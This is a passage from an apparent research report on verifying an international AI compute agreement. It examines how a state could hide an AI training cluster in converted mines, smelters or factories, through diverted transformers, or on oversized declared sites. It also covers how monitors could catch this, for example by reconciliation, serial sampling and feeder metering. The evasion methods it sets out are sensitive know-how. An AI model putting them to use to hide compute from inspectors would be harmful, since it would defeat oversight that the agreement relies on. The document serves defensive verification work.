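A register would be weakest in countries that prohibit mining. If several gigawatts of mines still operate in China, their owners have good reason to hide them from the government, and the government may be unwilling to report an industry it has tried to shut down. Monitors could ask such a state to list its former mines and show what became of each substation. The state would then have to explain what any large connection still drawing power was being used for.

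The register also has to cover planned mines. A company building a new mine has a legitimate reason to order a substation transformer, so monitors might match the order to the site and stop investigating. They should keep the order under review until an inspector has seen mining machines running there, and check the site again whenever it adds cooling equipment.

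## Converting factories, smelters and their substations

Many of heavy industry's large grid connections outlast the plants they served. Alcoa began smelting aluminum at Massena, New York, in 1903 to use cheap hydropower, and closed its East plant there in 2014. The site's existing equipment can still supply 435 megawatts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026). That is more than twice what the reference project would need. Cryptocurrency miners have used part of the building since 2018.

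### What different sites offer

A heavy-industry site typically has high-voltage lines, a substation, large buildings with strong floors, and roads that can carry very heavy loads. Its neighbors are used to trucks, and its utility to high power demand. Schörghuber and Trepte (2026), in *Industrial redevelopment offers an accelerated path for building data centres*, a guide for the consultancy PwC, add that existing zoning and environmental reviews can speed up permits. They also caution that the site's power may be under contract to someone else, and that while a printing plant might need only modest changes, other plants need demolition.

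The table gives typical ranges, though individual sites vary widely.

| Site | Power available | Load when working | Supply voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | Several hundred megawatts, and a few gigawatts at the largest | Almost constant, day and night | 110 to 330 kilovolts |
| Steel mill with electric arc furnaces | 50 to 200 megawatts | Rises and falls with each batch, about once an hour | 110 to 230 kilovolts |
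| Light factory | 5 to 30 megawatts | Follows the work shifts | 10 to 35 kilovolts |
| Power station | Several hundred megawatts to over 2 gigawatts | Sends power out and draws little | 110 to 500 kilovolts |

A smelter's load is the most like an AI training site's because it stays near its maximum all year. The smelter has to keep running because its molten metal starts to freeze if the power is off for more than a few hours. A light-industry factory has a useful building but far too little power, while a retired power station has the power lines but often no suitable building.

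### Which transformers a data center can reuse

A data center distributes alternating current around the site at 10 to 35 kilovolts. A smelter makes aluminum by passing direct current through hundreds of cells connected in series. Rectifier transformers lower the voltage to roughly 1,000 volts, and rectifiers then convert the alternating current to direct current. Delivering 150 megawatts at 1,000 volts takes 150,000 amperes, which requires massive metal bars and is practical only over short distances. The same power at 34.5 kilovolts needs about 2,600 amperes in each of three cables.

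Rectifier transformers are mostly useless for a data center. Nvidia's planned 800-volt direct-current racks would do little to change this, because a smelter's rectifiers feed one long circuit and can't isolate a fault in a single rack. A hidden site would probably use older chips, which mostly run on alternating current anyway.

Whether the builder needs new substation transformers depends on how the smelter was wired. Some smelters first lower the grid voltage to about 35 kilovolts with ordinary transformers, which a data center could reuse. Others connect the rectifier transformers directly to the high-voltage line, so a data center could reuse only the transformers that supply pumps, cranes and offices, which typically use around 5 percent of a smelter's power.

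Arc furnaces also have special transformers that a data center can't use, but it can reuse the ordinary transformers that usually supply them. At a power station, step-up transformers raise the generators' output from about 20 kilovolts to grid voltage. They can work in the opposite direction, though engineers would have to check the grounding, voltage control and protective relays.

| Site | Transformers the builder could reuse | Main purchases for the reference project |
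|---|---|---|
| Smelter with an intermediate voltage | Main substation units | 80 to 110 pad-mounted transformers, some switchgear, cooling plant |
| Smelter with rectifiers on the high-voltage line | Small auxiliary units | The same, plus 2 to 4 substation transformers |
| Arc-furnace steel mill | Main substation units, if large enough | The same as the first row, plus equipment to steady the voltage |
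| Light factory | A few small units | Nearly everything |
| Retired power station | Step-up units, after checks | The same as the first row |

A builder who converts a suitable site can avoid ordering a substation transformer, but would still have to order smaller transformers and cooling equipment. A baseline declaration should record the voltage on both sides of each large industrial transformer, because that shows which plants a builder could convert without buying a new substation transformer.

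### xAI's first data center in Memphis

The best-documented factory conversion is almost the same size as the reference project. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 AI chips in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports xAI's claim that it built the first system in 122 days and took another 92 to reach about 200,000 chips. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate of about 15 months for comparable clusters built by other companies.

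The factory provided the building but very little power. Only 8 megawatts were available when the site opened in July 2024, and 100,000 chips needed about 155, according to Tom's Hardware. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), planned to raise the old substation's capacity to 50 megawatts by adding circuit breakers. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* says that reaching 150 megawatts would take a new substation and $1.7 million of work on a 161-kilovolt line. Data Center Dynamics reported costs of $760,000 for the breakers and $24 million for the new substation.

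xAI used gas turbines until the new substation was ready. That was on May 1, 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), which adds that the site also had 150 megawatts of batteries. The new substation supplied 142 megawatts and the old one 8, MLGW (2025) reported, and another substation for a further 150 megawatts was under construction.

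xAI's new substation began supplying power 47 weeks after the project was announced, although US lead times for power transformers averaged 128 weeks in 2025. xAI must have ordered transformers well before the announcement or obtained them much faster than the average buyer, so monitors shouldn't rely on long lead times to delay a hidden project.

The project stayed secret for a while even though nobody was hiding it from inspectors. At the announcement in June 2024, the head of the chamber refused to give the location, citing "global security concerns". City council members told NPR they had learned of the project that day or the night before (Michigan Public, 2024), although the mayor and the utilities already knew. A newsletter article, *The Factory That Changed Everything*, reports that a holding company had bought the factory for $35 million in December 2023. It argues that public records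 revealed the project 187 days before the announcement, but does not show that anyone recognized the project from them at the time. The article's date for the new substation conflicts with the chamber's, so its other details may also be unreliable.

Once the site was running, outsiders could learn a lot about it from the air. Aerial photographs from March 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, according to the NAACP, an American civil rights group. xAI had applied for permits for only 15. Thermal images from a flight in April showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat, Gas Outlook reported.

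*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), identifies three substations, 12 turbines, cooling towers and rows of air-cooled chillers in an October 2025 satellite image of a data center. FAS notes that the main hall might not be recognizable without this equipment. Epoch AI's method of estimating power from cooling equipment gave 200 to 500 megawatts for the site, which was expected to have a capacity of 300 megawatts. But the analysts already knew where to look, and FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers.

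Most of the evidence that revealed the Memphis site was power and cooling equipment that the factory had lacked. A builder who started with a 400-megawatt smelter would need no turbines and perhaps no new substation, so some industrial conversions would probably be harder to detect than the one in Memphis.

### Smelters and power stations

The clearest smelter conversion is at Hawesville, Kentucky, where Century Aluminum stopped production in 2022, according to the Hoptown Chronicle's *Data center developer says it is committing to Beshear's requirements*. TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company, bought the site for $200 million in early 2026. In August, state regulators let it use the smelter's 482-megawatt connection, WEKU (2026) reported. The AI company Anthropic has leased 401 megawatts of IT power there for 20 years, according to w.media's *Kentucky regulators approve 482 MW power deal for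 TeraWulf's Justified Data Campus*. The connection's capacity is 1.2 times the leased IT power, the same ratio Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers.

The smelter's electricity contract, *RESA for Century Hawesville*, sets the delivery point where the smelter's equipment meets five 161-kilovolt circuits. The transformers beyond that point were therefore the smelter's responsibility, and a monitor would have to ask both the utility and the plant's owner about them.

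TeraWulf expects the buildings and site infrastructure to cost $3.5 billion to $4 billion, according to a regulatory filing, *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*. That is $8.7 million to $10 million per megawatt of IT power. At that rate, the reference project would cost $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion without its servers and network. The equivalent figure for an average new site is $1.8 billion, so the saving is modest, as it is with mines.

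The work is also slower than at Memphis. The first part of the site should open in the second half of 2027 and the rest in early 2028, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *TeraWulf与Anthropic签署20年AI数据中心租约，合同收入约190亿美元*. That is roughly a year and a half to two years after the purchase. TeraWulf is putting up new buildings, which satellites can photograph. The Massena plan also calls for a new data center, of 1.5 million square feet and 635 megawatts, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). These projects use a smelter's land and power lines more than its halls, so they are weak evidence that a builder could hide a large cluster inside a smelter.

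TeraWulf has also bought the Morgantown power station in Maryland, which provides about 1 of the 1.5 gigawatts reported in The Energy Mag's *Terawulf Adds 1.5 GW to AI Power Portfolio* (2026). Blum (2025), in *How the AI data center boom is breathing new life*, cites an estimate that at least 70 gigawatts of retired US coal capacity could be converted to other power sources. Reusing the retired plants' grid connections lets new power plants skip a two-year queue. At Homer City, Pennsylvania, developers plan a data center campus with its own gas-fired plant, due to open in 2027.

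A data center without its own power plant may not get the same shortcut, because the utility approved the old connection for sending power to the grid and would have to study whether the grid can supply a large new load. A government that wants a hidden site could tell the utility to skip the study, but the site would still need a source of power.

### Hiding a data center in a working plant

A closed plant that starts drawing 200 megawatts is easy to notice in utility data. A working plant offers better cover because it already uses a lot of power. The best-known version of this idea comes from Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In a 2024 podcast interview, *@Asianometry & Dylan Patel*, he suggested that China could stop production at an aluminum plant using more than 5 gigawatts, fill it with AI chips and build other plants to replace the lost metal. He doubted that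 outsiders could tell. Others have made the same claim about steel plants.

An aluminum smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of metal, while an arc-furnace steel mill uses about 0.6. If the reference project drew 210 megawatts all year, it would use 1.84 million megawatt-hours, enough to make about 131,000 tonnes of aluminum or 3.1 million tonnes of steel. A mill that makes a million tonnes of steel a year averages only 68 megawatts, so stopping its production entirely would free up less than a third of the power the project needs.

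A data center would also change the mill's load pattern, because the mill's demand drops sharply between batches and a data center would keep it high. A monitor who checked the mill's lowest readings each day would see them rise by nearly the full 210 megawatts. The furnaces disturb the voltage on nearby circuits, so the computers would need batteries, filters or a separate supply.

The claim about steel is weak for ordinary arc-furnace mills but harder to dismiss for the largest integrated steelworks, which make iron in blast furnaces. Such a steelworks may have its own power station of several hundred megawatts that burns waste gas from the furnaces, and this output may never pass through the public grid's meters.

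### Comparing output with electricity use

Monitors can look for hidden computing by comparing a plant's electricity use with its production. If a plant uses *E* megawatt-hours a year, makes *Q* tonnes and normally needs *k* megawatt-hours per tonne, its average unexplained power in megawatts is:

(*E* − *kQ*) / 8,760

The table shows what would happen if the reference project operated inside three plants, assuming that the smelters cut production to keep their total power use unchanged and the steel mill keeps up production and draws more power.

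| Plant | Total power | Output, tonnes a year | Megawatt-hours per tonne | Normal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter the size of Hawesville | 482 megawatts | 170,000 | 24.8 | 14 |
| Very large smelter | 5,000 megawatts | 3 million | 14.6 | 14 |
| Arc-furnace steel mill | 278 megawatts | 1 million | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The mismatch is far too large to explain as inefficiency at the Hawesville-sized smelter and the steel mill, but at the very large smelter it is only about 4 percent, which is less than the ordinary variation between smelters. Converting the whole plant, as Patel suggests, would be much easier to detect than using a small part of it.

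A state could report false production figures to make the ratio look normal, but it would also have to account for the materials. A smelter needs nearly two tonnes of alumina, the refined ore, for each tonne of aluminum. Hiding the loss of 131,000 tonnes of aluminum would also require false records for about 250,000 tonnes of alumina. Suppliers, railways and customers, some of them abroad, would have their own records.

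National statistics would do little to reveal the conversion. China makes more than 40 million tonnes of aluminum a year, so losing the smelter's production would reduce national output by about 0.3 percent. If the state built a replacement smelter, as Patel suggests, output would not fall at all. The replacement would need its own transformers, but a monitor who matched the order to a genuine aluminum plant would stop investigating. Monitors therefore need production and electricity figures for each large plant, including the old smelter after its replacement opens.

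### Money, heat and workers

Commercial owners have good reason to choose data centers over smelting. A new American smelter needs power at about $40 per megawatt-hour to compete, while a data center can still operate at about $115, according to an estimate by the US policy group SAFE, cited by 凤凰网. A smelter closing and a data center opening are therefore ordinary business events in the United States. An unexplained drop in production at a smelter that keeps its full power supply is much harder to justify.

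A hidden operator could afford the lost production. At an illustrative aluminum price of $3,000 a tonne, 131,000 tonnes a year would bring in $393 million before production costs, or about 7 percent of the reference project's $5.7 billion cost. The lost production would matter more if the country were short of metal or power.

Replacing 210 megawatts of smelting with computing would also roughly double the heat released, and the heat would leave from different equipment at a much lower temperature. The cells in a smelter run at about 960 degrees Celsius and turn roughly half of their electricity into heat, which leaves mainly through roof vents. The other half goes into separating the metal from the ore. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which leaves the cooling plant at a few tens of degrees.

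A smelter provides better cover than a steelworks for a data center's electricity use, but worse cover for its cooling. A smelter would have little ordinary use for six large cooling towers, so a monitor who noticed the order or saw the towers from above could ask about them. A steelworks already has large cooling towers for its furnaces and casting machines, so a few more might not attract attention.

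The workforce also makes a secret conversion difficult, because smelters and steel mills employ hundreds of people who would notice a closed hall full of computers or the loss of their jobs. TeraWulf expects to employ 800 to 1,000 people at Hawesville during construction and about 95, plus Anthropic's own staff, once the site is complete. A working plant has dust, vibration and, in a smelter, strong magnetic fields, so the computers would probably need a separate or sealed building. The plant's regular workers would be nearby while electricians and network technicians installed the computers.

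### How easy disguise would be

Teague and colleagues conclude that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than hiding it underground or underwater. They argue that the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, that staff coming and going would look normal, and that construction would attract far less attention than laying cables at sea. They acknowledge that, once built, such a site may be easier to detect than an underwater one. Their argument is only a paragraph long, and they do not measure how often monitors would find a disguised site.

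The argument is convincing for the building but less so for the power supply, which the paragraph does not discuss for industrial sites. The Memphis site needed additional turbines and new substations, and the operator of a working plant has to explain where its electricity went. None of the conversions described here was meant to fool inspectors, so we can't tell from them how well a deliberate disguise would work.

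### Keeping track of industrial connections

An agreement could extend the register of mines to every industrial site with a connection above, say, 50 megawatts, including closed plants and retired power stations. Utilities already have much of the necessary information. MLGW requires a technical study before it connects any load of 5 megawatts or more, and a similar rule elsewhere would create a record when a closed site came back into use.

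Monitors could start with closed smelters, which are few enough to visit regularly. The United States had about 30 primary smelters in 1980, and only a handful still operate. Visits every three months, as for mines, would probably have caught the 122-day project in Memphis before it was finished. There are too many light factories to visit this often, but a light factory would need a new substation or its own power plant to run the reference project, so monitors could rely on equipment orders and utility records.

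When a working smelter or steelworks orders a large transformer, monitors should compare the plant's later production with its electricity use before concluding that the transformer was for production. At the largest plants, where the reference project's demand could fit within normal variation in electricity use, monitors would also need separate meters on the main production lines and access to any building with its own power supply and cooling.

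## Diverting equipment from declared projects

A state with no suitable mine or smelter to convert can divert new equipment from a project the agreement allows. It orders transformers for a declared data center, the manufacturer reports the sale, and the monitor matches the order to the site. The state then sends some of the units to an undeclared site. It has to hide only where those units go, because the order is on record and has a lawful explanation.

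Diversion can also save time. A declared project may already have transformers on site or in production, so the hidden project avoids the long wait for a new order.

A hidden site that gets diverted equipment still needs construction work, power and staff. Diversion also creates a new trace, a gap between the equipment the declared site received and what inspectors can find there.

### Where units leave the record

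Equipment leaves legitimate projects all the time, so a monitor needs to know which piece of evidence would settle each case.

| Point of departure | Ordinary reason | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus order | The design changed after the order | The site's electrical design, filed before the purchase |
| Delivery to a contractor's yard | The contractor serves several sites | Confirmation that each unit reached its site |
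| Spares | Replacements take years to arrive | A declared storage place that inspectors can visit |
| Canceled project | Permits or financing fell through | A new owner and location for each unit |
| Replacement | A unit failed, or the site needed a larger one | The old unit, or proof of its destruction |
| Resale | The owner no longer needs the unit | A declaration by the buyer |

Replacements are easy to overlook because the old equipment may still work. When a declared data center switches from air-cooled to liquid-cooled chips, it may remove dozens of working air-cooled chillers that would suit a hidden cluster of older chips.

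### Reconciliation

Reconciliation means comparing the equipment a project received with the equipment its owner can account for. For each type of equipment:

missing = delivered − installed − held as spares − retired − resold

Suppose a declared program with 1,000 megawatts of IT power receives 640 pad-mounted transformers. Inspectors find 579 installed and 20 in storage, and the owner has papers showing that 6 were scrapped and 10 were sold. That leaves 25 missing. At 1.9 megawatts each, they could supply about 48 megawatts of computing equipment, or nearly a third of the reference project.

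The manufacturer can supply the first number, but the other four come from the owner, so the result is only as reliable as the inspectors' checks on those four. For example, the monitor should subtract a unit sold to a dealer from the missing total only once it knows where the unit went next.

### Redundancy and spares

Without an inspection, a monitor would find it hard to estimate from a site's capacity how many transformers it should have, because data centers differ in how much reserve equipment they install. If N is the number of units needed to carry the full load, an N+1 design adds one reserve unit to each group, and a 2N design duplicates everything.

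A 1,000-megawatt program needs 526 pad-mounted transformers of the usual size to carry its computing load. It needs 579 with one reserve unit for every ten, 658 with one for every four, and 1,052 with a 2N design, which duplicates every unit. Legitimate orders for two programs of the same capacity could therefore differ by 526 transformers, enough to supply another 1,000 megawatts. An owner who orders for a 2N design but builds without the duplicates could divert half of the order.

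Spare-part policy has a similar effect on substation transformers. Ten declared sites of 100 megawatts each, with two 150 MVA transformers per site, would have 20 transformers installed. One owner might keep two spares for the whole group, for a total of 22, while a more cautious owner might keep one at each site, for a total of 30. Both policies are reasonable, but the eight extra transformers could power four projects like the reference project, at two transformers each.

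An agreement could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the owner to file each site's electrical design and spares policy before ordering equipment. The monitor would compare the installed equipment with that design, and the owner would have to explain any later change. Reserve equipment kept at the declared site is a separate problem, because the owner could use it to run more chips there.

### How much a declared program can hide

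The capacity that could be hidden is the program's size multiplied by the share of its equipment that monitors allow to go unexplained. If monitors of a 1,000-megawatt program allow 10 percent, they could miss equipment for 100 megawatts, or two-thirds of the reference project. At 1,500 megawatts, the same 10 percent would cover the whole project.

| Declared program | Hidden with 10% slack | Hidden with 2% slack | Hidden with 0.5% slack | Slack that would hide the reference project |
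|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts | 100 megawatts | 20 megawatts | 5 megawatts | 15% |
| 5,000 megawatts | 500 megawatts | 100 megawatts | 25 megawatts | 3% |
| 20,000 megawatts | 2,000 megawatts | 400 megawatts | 100 megawatts | 0.75% |

A tolerance that seems strict for one campus is far too loose for a whole country. Wood Mackenzie expects the United States to add 20,000 megawatts a year. At that rate, the equipment for a reference project would make up less than 1 percent of the country's purchases, so its diversion could go unnoticed under a 1 percent tolerance.

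The three levels of slack are illustrative, but they roughly correspond to different monitoring methods. A monitor who only compares orders with declared capacity has to allow for differences in design, so 10 percent slack is optimistic. Counting the installed units and spares at every site removes most of that allowance. Checking serial numbers reduces it further, because the owner can't show the same 20 spares to inspectors at two sites.

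Serial numbers also let monitors check a sample instead of every unit. Suppose that *N* numbered transformers should be at the declared sites and that *m* of them are missing. If inspectors choose *n* at random, the probability that they find at least one missing is about:

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*n*

The reference project needs 79 pad-mounted transformers for its computing equipment. If all of them were diverted from the 1,000-megawatt program, inspectors would need to check about 19 units for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They would need to check about 100 for the 5,000-megawatt program and 400 for the 20,000-megawatt one. This works only if the owner commits to the location of every unit before the inspectors draw the sample, and the inspectors arrive before anyone can move equipment.

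Inspectors should account for every substation transformer rather than a sample, because a 1,000-megawatt program needs only about seven 225 MVA units, plus reserves. A single unit of that size could just carry the reference project's full load of 221 MVA, with nothing in reserve.

### Comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors use a similar equation. They take the material a plant had at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero even when no one has diverted any, because liquids and powders stick to pipes and every measurement has some error.

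The IAEA judges these differences against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one nuclear weapon, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, might handle 8,000 kilograms of it a year with a measurement error of about 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it is at least about 3.3 times the error, which is some 260 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities.

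Accounting alone therefore can't protect such a plant. Baker explains that inspectors also verify the layout of declared nuclear facilities and keep them under surveillance. On-site inspections under the US-Soviet treaties limiting numbers of weapons mostly needed only simple measurements.

Transformers are more like the weapons because they are counted as whole units, so each discrepancy concerns a particular transformer with an identifying number, a rating and a last recorded location. Records will still contain mistakes. If half a percent of the entries for a 20,000-megawatt program were wrong, about 53 pad-mounted transformers would seem to be missing. But inspectors could look for each of those 53, which they can't do with a measurement error.

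An AI agreement would need its own version of the significant quantity, which would depend on the agreement's training cap. Eight missing pad-mounted transformers could supply 15 megawatts, enough for a tenth of the reference project. At rated speed, a cluster of that size would pass a cap of 10^24 operations in a little over a day but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. Monitors should therefore treat eight missing units as serious under the lower cap but could tolerate them for a while under the higher one.

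Monitors should account for large transformers at least every three months. Diverted transformers are useless until someone has built a site for them, which could take as little as four months, as it did for xAI in Memphis. The IAEA uses similar reasoning for separated plutonium. It aims to detect a loss within about a month, because turning the plutonium into a weapon could take only weeks.

Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Reconciliation likewise can't find equipment that a hidden project bought separately.

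### Diverted AI servers

Export-control cases provide recent evidence of how diversion works. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers have to give sellers and officials a believable destination elsewhere.

The largest case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be the end user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went on to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. For comparison, the reference project's servers and network would cost $3.9 billion.

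Ting-Wei Sun, one of the three men charged, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, and the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

The buyer's growing purchases led Super Micro's compliance team to hold shipments and begin audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that an audit in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that inspectors had seen non-working replicas. They also allege that a surveillance camera filmed Sun and others changing serial-number labels in December, just before an inspection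 by the US Department of Commerce.

An outside commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) concluded that the company's compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme. This is compatible with the account of the audits, in which staff noticed something odd about the orders but the physical count then falsely reassured them.

Other cases are smaller. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) puts the total value of diverted goods in four American cases, including Super Micro's, at about $974 million. *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (ABC News, 2026) gives unusually exact figures for a fifth case.

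| Case | Quantity, according to prosecutors | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia |
| EarthMade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million of chips, exported or attempted | Overseas from the United States, under false product labels |
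| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips exported, 50 H200 chips stopped | Malaysia and Thailand |
| Taiwan | 74 servers delivered, 56 stopped | 50 through Indonesia, 16 direct, 8 through Japan and Hong Kong |

These totals are small compared with the roughly one million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think may be unaccounted for. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that 27 servers in one EarthMade order cost about $7.6 million. If that price were typical and each server held eight chips, $974 million would buy about 28,000 chips, or less than 3 percent of the million. The cases also involve schemes that failed, so they provide less evidence about any that are still working.

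The authorities uncovered these cases in several ways. In Florida, agents stopped a second shipment after the first had left. The EarthMade charges followed an FBI investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In Taiwan, Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of two former employees.

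The Taiwanese case also shows why monitors shouldn't rely on a supplier's own checks, even if most of its staff are honest. Orders for more than eight servers required company staff to check the customer's site, but 74 servers still reached China. Prosecutors called an Nvidia manager the "key figure" who had authorized the equipment's release. In the Super Micro case, a co-founder was charged.

Governments have also had to keep extending controls to new routes. Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not require licenses when EarthMade's servers left the United States. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced license requirements for advanced chips going to both countries and to Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. An AI agreement could avoid some of these repeated extensions by having manufacturers report every large transformer,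 whatever its destination.

### Checking power equipment

Servers are easier to divert than substation transformers. A shipping firm can repack servers in plain boxes, while a large transformer needs special transport and often a route survey. Pad-mounted transformers fit on ordinary trucks, so they are closer to servers in how easily they can be diverted. But size alone doesn't prevent diversion. In February 2026, the United States fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally sending $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary (Fortune, 2026).

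The Super Micro case suggests that monitors should test equipment as well as count it. An installed transformer is fairly easy to check because it carries a measurable load. Spares are harder to check because they carry no load and their labels prove little. Inspectors could repeat some of the factory tests on a random sample of spares, or at least open the cabinet of a pad-mounted unit.

Monitors would also need to act sooner. In the Super Micro case, the August audit took place about three months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China. An agreement could require the manufacturer to report when a large unit leaves the factory and the site to confirm its arrival within, say, 30 days. If the site didn't confirm, an inquiry would start while the trucking company's staff still remembered the job. Anyone who bought a unit secondhand would take over the duty to report its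 location.

In the server cases, the US and Taiwanese governments were trying to stop the diversion, but under an AI agreement the government might be organizing it, with control over the police, the customs service and perhaps the transformer factory. Monitors would then depend more on their own inspectors, foreign suppliers and whistleblowers. Diversion needs help from some of the declared project's staff, and Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

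Such a government could also take transformers from its grid company instead of from declared data centers. A large utility buys far more of them than any single AI program does. Strict reconciliation at data centers could therefore lead governments to divert transformers from utilities instead, unless the agreement also covered the large transformers that utilities buy.

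## Building declared data centers larger than their declared use needs

Oversizing, unlike diversion, leaves no equipment missing. The state openly orders every transformer, breaker and chiller and installs each one where it said it would, hiding only the purpose of part of the site.

Purchase records can still show that a site is large for its declared purpose, and a monitor can ask why. But honest operators also build more than they currently use, so the state will usually have a believable answer.

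### Three uses for the surplus

The operator could leave some halls empty when inspectors first visit and fill them with undeclared chips later. It could build a room that does not appear on the plans and power it from the site's own switchgear. Or it could train an undeclared model on declared chips, which takes no extra equipment if the site has more chips than its declared work needs.

Empty halls and secret rooms are useful only to a state with chips that monitors don't know about, probably old ones if the agreement tracks new production. Any state with a large declared site could misuse its declared chips. This is also harder to detect, because inspectors would need to know what the chips are computing.

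### How much spare capacity an honest site has

A data center's size in megawatts can mean several different things, as this example site shows.

| Measure | Meaning | Example site |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | What the substation transformers could deliver together | 855 megawatts |
| Grid connection | The most the utility has agreed to supply | 640 megawatts |
| Peak demand | IT power plus cooling and electrical losses | 520 megawatts |
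| IT power | What the computing equipment uses at full load | 400 megawatts |
| Actual draw | The average meter reading over a year | 364 megawatts |

The site has four 225 MVA transformers. Three can carry the full 640 megawatts, and the fourth is a reserve. The operator asked the utility for 120 megawatts more than its present equipment can use, to leave room for growth. The reserve transformer and the extra 120 megawatts are assumptions, because operators' policies differ. The other ratios come from Epoch AI. The 96 AI data centers in its database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total capacity, a ratio of 1.3. Epoch AI also estimates that these sites typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The table uses 70 percent.

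This legitimate site has a grid connection 276 megawatts larger than its average draw. At the same ratio of total to IT power, the reference project would need 195 megawatts, so it would fit within that margin. Their combined load would exceed the connection only when the declared chips were near their peak, and the operator could slow the hidden chips at those times. A monitor who compared only transformer capacity with electricity use would find a ratio of more than two to one even though nothing illegal was happening.

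### Comparing the building with its plans

Nuclear inspectors also have to check that a declared plant contains only what its operator says it does. The operator fills in a questionnaire about the plant's purpose, capacity, layout and flow of material, and updates it when something changes. IAEA inspectors then visit to confirm that the operator built and runs the plant as described, a process the agency calls design information verification. States once had to send the information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but since 1992 the IAEA has asked for it as soon as a state decides to build.

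A data center's plans would show the floor area, power supply and cooling of every hall. Inspectors would measure the building, follow the cables from the switchgear and the pipes from the cooling plant, and look for any that lead somewhere unexpected. They should visit during construction, while the cables and pipes are still easy to see.

This check works best against undeclared rooms. Even at the high density that Riot planned for its AI buildings in Texas, the reference project would fill about 14,000 square meters, which is too much to leave off a floor plan. A tenth of the project would need 1,400 square meters, which could pass for storage, but a storage room would not need cabling for 15 megawatts. The check does not help against an empty hall that the plans show as a growth reserve, or against misuse of declared chips, because in both cases the building matches its plans.

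### Metering the feeders

If the whole reference project were hidden at the example site, a meter at the grid connection would detect it, because average draw would rise from 364 to 559 megawatts, more than the declared equipment could use even at full load. But the operator could add 156 megawatts of average draw and claim that the declared chips were running at full load all the time. That would supply about 120 megawatts of hidden IT power, enough for four-fifths of the reference project.

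Meters on the feeders, the cables that supply each hall, would close most of this gap. A hall the operator declares empty should draw little more power than its lighting needs, and inspectors could seal its breakers so nobody could switch it on unnoticed. The readings for all the halls and the cooling plant should also add up to the site's total, apart from losses. If monitors could account for all but 2 percent of the example site's average draw, a secret room could draw only about 7 megawatts without being detected.

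Meters at the grid connection don't measure electricity from on-site turbines, generators or batteries. Baker and colleagues suggest placing meters at the servers' power distribution units, where they would measure electricity from every source.

Even a perfect meter gives only a loose limit on how much computing the declared chips did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could fit within a known amount of energy. The energy that a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the data, the clock speed and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could run the declared work economically, let the monitor assume that it used more energy, and spend the difference on hidden work. As a share of what the chips could do in the declared number format, the hidden work can reach about:

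*h* × (*a* − *b*) / *c*

Here *h* is the share of the chips' capacity that the declared work uses, *a* and *b* are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and *c* is the lowest energy per hidden operation. Uncertainty about cooling and other overhead adds a little more. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. But Nvidia's A100 chip can do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit integers as with the usual 16-bit numbers. If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes half the chips' time, hidden 8-bit work in the other half could equal the chips' full declared capacity.

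Kimpson and colleagues estimated from measurements on A100 GPUs that hidden work could, in the worst case, reach 1.16 times the declared capacity. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 times under the strictest conditions, which included letting the monitor re-run the declared work and measure its energy use.

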